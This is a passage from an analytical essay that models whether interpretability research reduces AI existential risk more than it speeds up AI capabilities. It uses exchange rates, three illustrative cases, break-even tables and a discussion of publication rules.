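With r at 10 per cent and b at 0.1 points, X is about 0.08 points per month if R is 10 per cent, and zero if R is 1 per cent. In an early interview with the charitable funder Open Philanthropy, Paul Christiano was highly uncertain about the overall effect of faster AI progress, including its sign. He said it might leave society less prepared, but that AI could also help with other existential risks.

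People also disagree about how much safety work a delay would produce. In an online debate, one participant thought a well-timed pause of five years or less could halve the risk. If the risk is 20 per cent, halving it with a five-year pause would reduce it by an average of 0.17 percentage points per month. Another participant doubted that even a long delay would reduce the risk by more than a tiny amount.

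Nick Bostrom, who proposed differential technological development in 2002, has since made a case for speed. In *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence* (2026), he considers only the interests of people now alive. About 170,000 people die every day, or roughly 0.06 per cent of the world's population each month, and a superintelligence that goes well might prevent most of those deaths. By this standard, a month of delay is worthwhile only if it lowers the risk of everyone dying by more than about 0.06 percentage points. In many of Bostrom's calculations, the best delay is short or zero. For many sets of assumptions, he favours moving quickly to highly capable AI and then pausing briefly before full deployment.

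This is close to the opposite of Gan's result, in which early months are worth the most. In Gan's model, safety research is equally productive throughout, but a later pause can be worth more if people learn more from research on advanced systems.

Bostrom says in the online version of *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence* that he left out an analysis aimed at minimising existential risk. Someone who gives great weight to future generations would hardly change X because of deaths during a delay. In *Full speed ahead*, the mathematician Haggstrom calls this kind of accelerationism abhorrent in present circumstances.

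| Basis for the estimate | X, in points per month |
|---|---|
| Habryka: progress 10 per cent faster | 0.01 to 0.09 |
| *A simple model of AGI deployment risk*, with a 10 per cent risk from AI | 0.08 |
| Commenter on Soares's 2022 post: 12 months of preparation instead of six | 0.08 to 0.17 |
| A five-year pause that halves a 20 per cent risk | 0.17 |
| Greenblatt: ten years of safety work or almost none | 0.57 |
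| Gan: slower research during the takeoff | 2.1 |
| Gan: a pause at the start of the takeoff | 2.9 |
| Gan: a one-month pause at the end of the takeoff | −11 |
| Bostrom: deaths during a month of delay | subtract 0.06 from any of the above |

The positive values differ by a factor of about 300. More careful modelling will not narrow this range much by itself, because every model depends on how much protection a month of safety research provides. As Gan points out, nobody has measured that.

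### Three cases

The cases below apply the formula to the whole field over ten years, using illustrative numbers. The sceptic doubts that interpretability research speeds up AI capabilities much, and the worrier thinks it speeds them up a lot.

| Input | Sceptic | Middle | Worrier |
|---|---|---|---|
| S, gain from tools (points) | 0.50 | 0.20 | 0.03 |
| E, evidential value (points) | 0.20 | 0.05 | 0 |
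| M, movement of people (points) | +0.02 | 0 | −0.02 |
| X, exchange rate (points per month) | 0.05 | 0.10 | 0.57 |
| F, ordinary acceleration (months) | 0.03 | 0.09 | 0.90 |
| p, chance of a breakthrough | 0.1% | 1% | 10% |
| B, months a breakthrough saves | 10 | 10 | 25 |
| d, counterfactual share | 0.2 | 0.5 | 0.8 |
| **A, counterfactual acceleration (months)** | 0.008 | 0.095 | 2.7 |
| **X·A, cost (points)** | 0.0004 | 0.0095 | 1.55 |
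| **Net effect (points)** | **+0.72** | **+0.24** | **−1.54** |

The tool cuts the risk by 5 points in the sceptic's case, 2 in the middle case and 0.3 in the worrier's. As in the timing model, S is a tenth of this cut.

The estimate of E starts from the example in which interpretability added 2 points to what behavioural tests already provided. A one-in-ten chance that a company acts on the result reduces this to 0.2. The middle case reduces it further because rivals may undo most of the benefit of one company's caution. The worrier expects companies to ignore the evidence. The values of M are placeholders because nobody has converted career moves into points of risk.

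The sceptic's X is in the middle of Habryka's range, the middle X comes from the timing model, and the worrier's X comes from Greenblatt. F is one day, 2.7 days or 27 days, all calculated from field size. The 27-day value is based on the assumption that interpretability is as useful for capabilities as direct work.

The probabilities of a breakthrough, meaning a tenfold efficiency gain, are guesses. Such a gain saves about 10 months if the estimate includes growth in computing power and 25 months if it doesn't. The value of d is 0.2 if mainstream researchers would have found most of the capability insights themselves and 0.8 if they would have found few of them.

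### What would change the sign

The next table gives the value of each input at which the net effect is zero, with the other inputs held fixed. "None" means no possible value of that input changes the sign.

| Input changed | Break-even in the middle case | Break-even in the worrier's case |
|---|---|---|
| S | none | 1.57 points |
| E | none | 1.54 points |
| M | −0.24 points | +1.52 points |
| X | 2.6 points per month | 0.004 points per month |
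| F | 4.9 months | none |
| p | 49% | none |
| B | 491 months | none |
| d | none | 0.005 |

It is hard to reverse the sign of the middle case by changing one input. Either S or E would still outweigh the downside if the other were zero. The chance of a breakthrough would have to be about 50%, or X would have to be near the top of the published range. The estimate is more vulnerable to the movement of people, because a loss of 0.24 points would reverse the sign and no data rule that out. In the sceptic's case, only M could plausibly reverse the sign, and it would have to be −0.70.

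Two moderate changes to the middle case can together make the net effect negative, even though neither does so alone. Raising X to the worrier's 0.57 leaves a net effect of +0.20, and so does raising the chance of a breakthrough to 10 per cent. Making both changes lowers it to −0.06. The harm is calculated by multiplying its factors, so a pessimistic value for one increases the harm added by pessimistic values for the others.

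The worrier's result is even harder to reverse by changing one assumption. For the field to break even, the tool would have to cut the risk by about 16 points instead of 0.3. If the worrier used the middle case's chance of a breakthrough, the field would still come out harmful, because the 27 days of ordinary acceleration outweigh such small benefits.

### Rare events on both sides

If a tenfold efficiency gain saves 25 months, a 1 per cent chance of one speeds up AI by about 7.6 days in expectation, before the counterfactual discount. In the calculation based on field size, the field's ordinary work speeds up AI by about one day. If the chance of a tenfold gain is higher than about 1 in 770, that possibility adds more expected acceleration than everything else the field does.

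Counting the growth of computing power, as the middle case does, reduces the 7.6 days to about three. Breakthroughs still account for just over half of the acceleration in the middle case and about three-quarters in the worrier's case.

The possible outcomes differ widely from the average. In the middle case, there is a 99 per cent chance of no breakthrough, in which case the harm from acceleration is less than 0.005 points. If a breakthrough does happen, the harm is about 0.50 points, twice the benefit. Interpretability could therefore be a good bet and still do net harm.

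The safety gain is just as rare. An S of 0.20 means the tool prevents a catastrophe in one possible future out of 500 and makes no difference in the rest. We can learn little about either probability from a few years of experience.

### Inputs that depend on each other

The tables treat the inputs as if people could choose them separately, but S and X both depend on P, the number of points by which ten years of preparation would reduce the risk. X is then P/120. By the earlier estimate from conference papers, interpretability speeds up safety research by about 11 per cent, which over ten years is equivalent to 13 extra months of that research. If safety research is what makes preparation valuable, interpretability is worth about 13·P/120 points, and it breaks even when

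13·P/120 = A·P/120

so A = 13 months. P cancels out. On these assumptions, interpretability does net good unless it brings AI forward by more than 13 months, however much or little a month is worth.

This makes the worrier's position harder to defend. Greenblatt's figures for X imply that ten years of preparation would cut the risk by 68 points, and 11 per cent of that is about 7.5 points. The worrier credits interpretability with 0.03. Both beliefs can be true if most of the value of preparation comes from governments and institutions, or if interpretability is much less useful than other safety research. At the worrier's acceleration of 2.7 months, the field's benefit and harm would balance if an interpretability paper did about a fifth as much for safety as the average paper in other safety research.

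If Lucius Bushnaq is right about how much understanding it takes to detect deception, a large safety gain (S) comes with a high chance of a capability breakthrough (p). An estimate that takes S from an optimist about interpretability and p from the field's weak record so far would then be too favourable.

### One project and the field's average

The next project may not be worth doing even if the field's average effect is positive. Suppose a project in the middle case provides 1 per cent of the field's benefits but half of the field's chance of a breakthrough. Its benefit and expected harm are both 0.0025 points, so its net effect is zero, while the field as a whole gains 0.24 points.

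*The risk-reward tradeoff of interpretability research* gives some guidance on which projects are riskier. Elliot McKernon and Justin Shovelain think that working out an AI's values is much safer than working out its plans, because developers could use knowledge of its plans to make it better at planning. They are unsure about research on how a network's internal symbols come to refer to things in the world. This research might help people give an AI human values, but might also remove a limit on what AI can do.

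They add that if someone will deploy an extremely powerful AI regardless, understanding it becomes more valuable and side effects on capabilities may no longer matter. In the formula, S rises and A falls close to zero. So the same project could be a bad idea now but a good one shortly before such a deployment.

### Following a rule instead

Some people would rather follow a rule against advancing capabilities than weigh each case. Dan Hendrycks and Mantas Mazeika's stricter standard is one such rule. McKernon and Shovelain's simplest advice, to choose research areas with no applications to capabilities, is similar.

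An anonymous expert thinks that "any marginal slowdown of capabilities advancements" is important, because AI is a small field in which a few top researchers and engineers account for much of the progress, so individuals shouldn't assume that their effect is negligible. But the expert was warning people about jobs in capabilities research, not about the side effects of safety research. One reader also objected that the type of capability matters, since a model that became slightly better at making itself understandable to people would probably be safer.

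The three cases are another reason to have a rule. Informed people could defend most of the inputs, yet the results range from +0.72 to −1.54, so researchers who want to publish can usually find numbers that allow it. If several teams have the same risky idea, the most optimistic team may publish it even though the others would have kept it private.

Christiano rejected this approach in his exchange with Hendrycks. He said he was not much inclined to let ends justify means, but he thought that avoiding capability externalities on principle misused deontology, the view that some acts are right or wrong whatever their consequences. He thought most of the good arguments for deontology do not apply here, and that the question should be quantitative.

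He did not list those arguments. One common argument is that rules stop people from sacrificing some individuals for the benefit of others. It has little force against a typical interpretability paper, which harms nobody directly and may bring AI forward by minutes. Another argument, that rules guard against self-serving reasoning, does apply, because researchers gain status from publishing and judge their own work.

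But a strict rule would mean giving up the field in the middle case, losing 0.25 points of benefit to avoid less than 0.01 points of harm. It might not even avoid that harm. McKernon and Shovelain suspect that commercially motivated researchers vastly outnumber safety-minded ones in interpretability, so the field would change little without the safety-minded ones. They see this as a reason for safety-minded people to consider other work, but if they are right, those people would also prevent little acceleration by leaving.

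Others have proposed opposite rules. Habryka's opponent thought that once researchers decide not to aim at capabilities, the side effects of their work probably don't matter when judged in advance. Another online writer went further, advising people to stop worrying about timelines, a worry the writer attributed partly to loss aversion, and to think only about how to reduce AI risk. A commenter replied that timelines matter because they affect the risk. The commenter is right in principle, but the difference is small for most projects. The advice fails for the occasional project with a real chance of a breakthrough.

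Researchers can combine the two approaches by weighing ordinary projects and keeping a fixed rule for results that look like large efficiency gains, such as not publishing them until outsiders have reviewed the risk. The rule would seldom apply, so it would hold back little safety research. In the worrier's case, breakthroughs account for 1.14 of the 1.55 points of harm. A rule that stopped half of them from spreading would remove 0.57 points, but the net effect would still be about −0.97.
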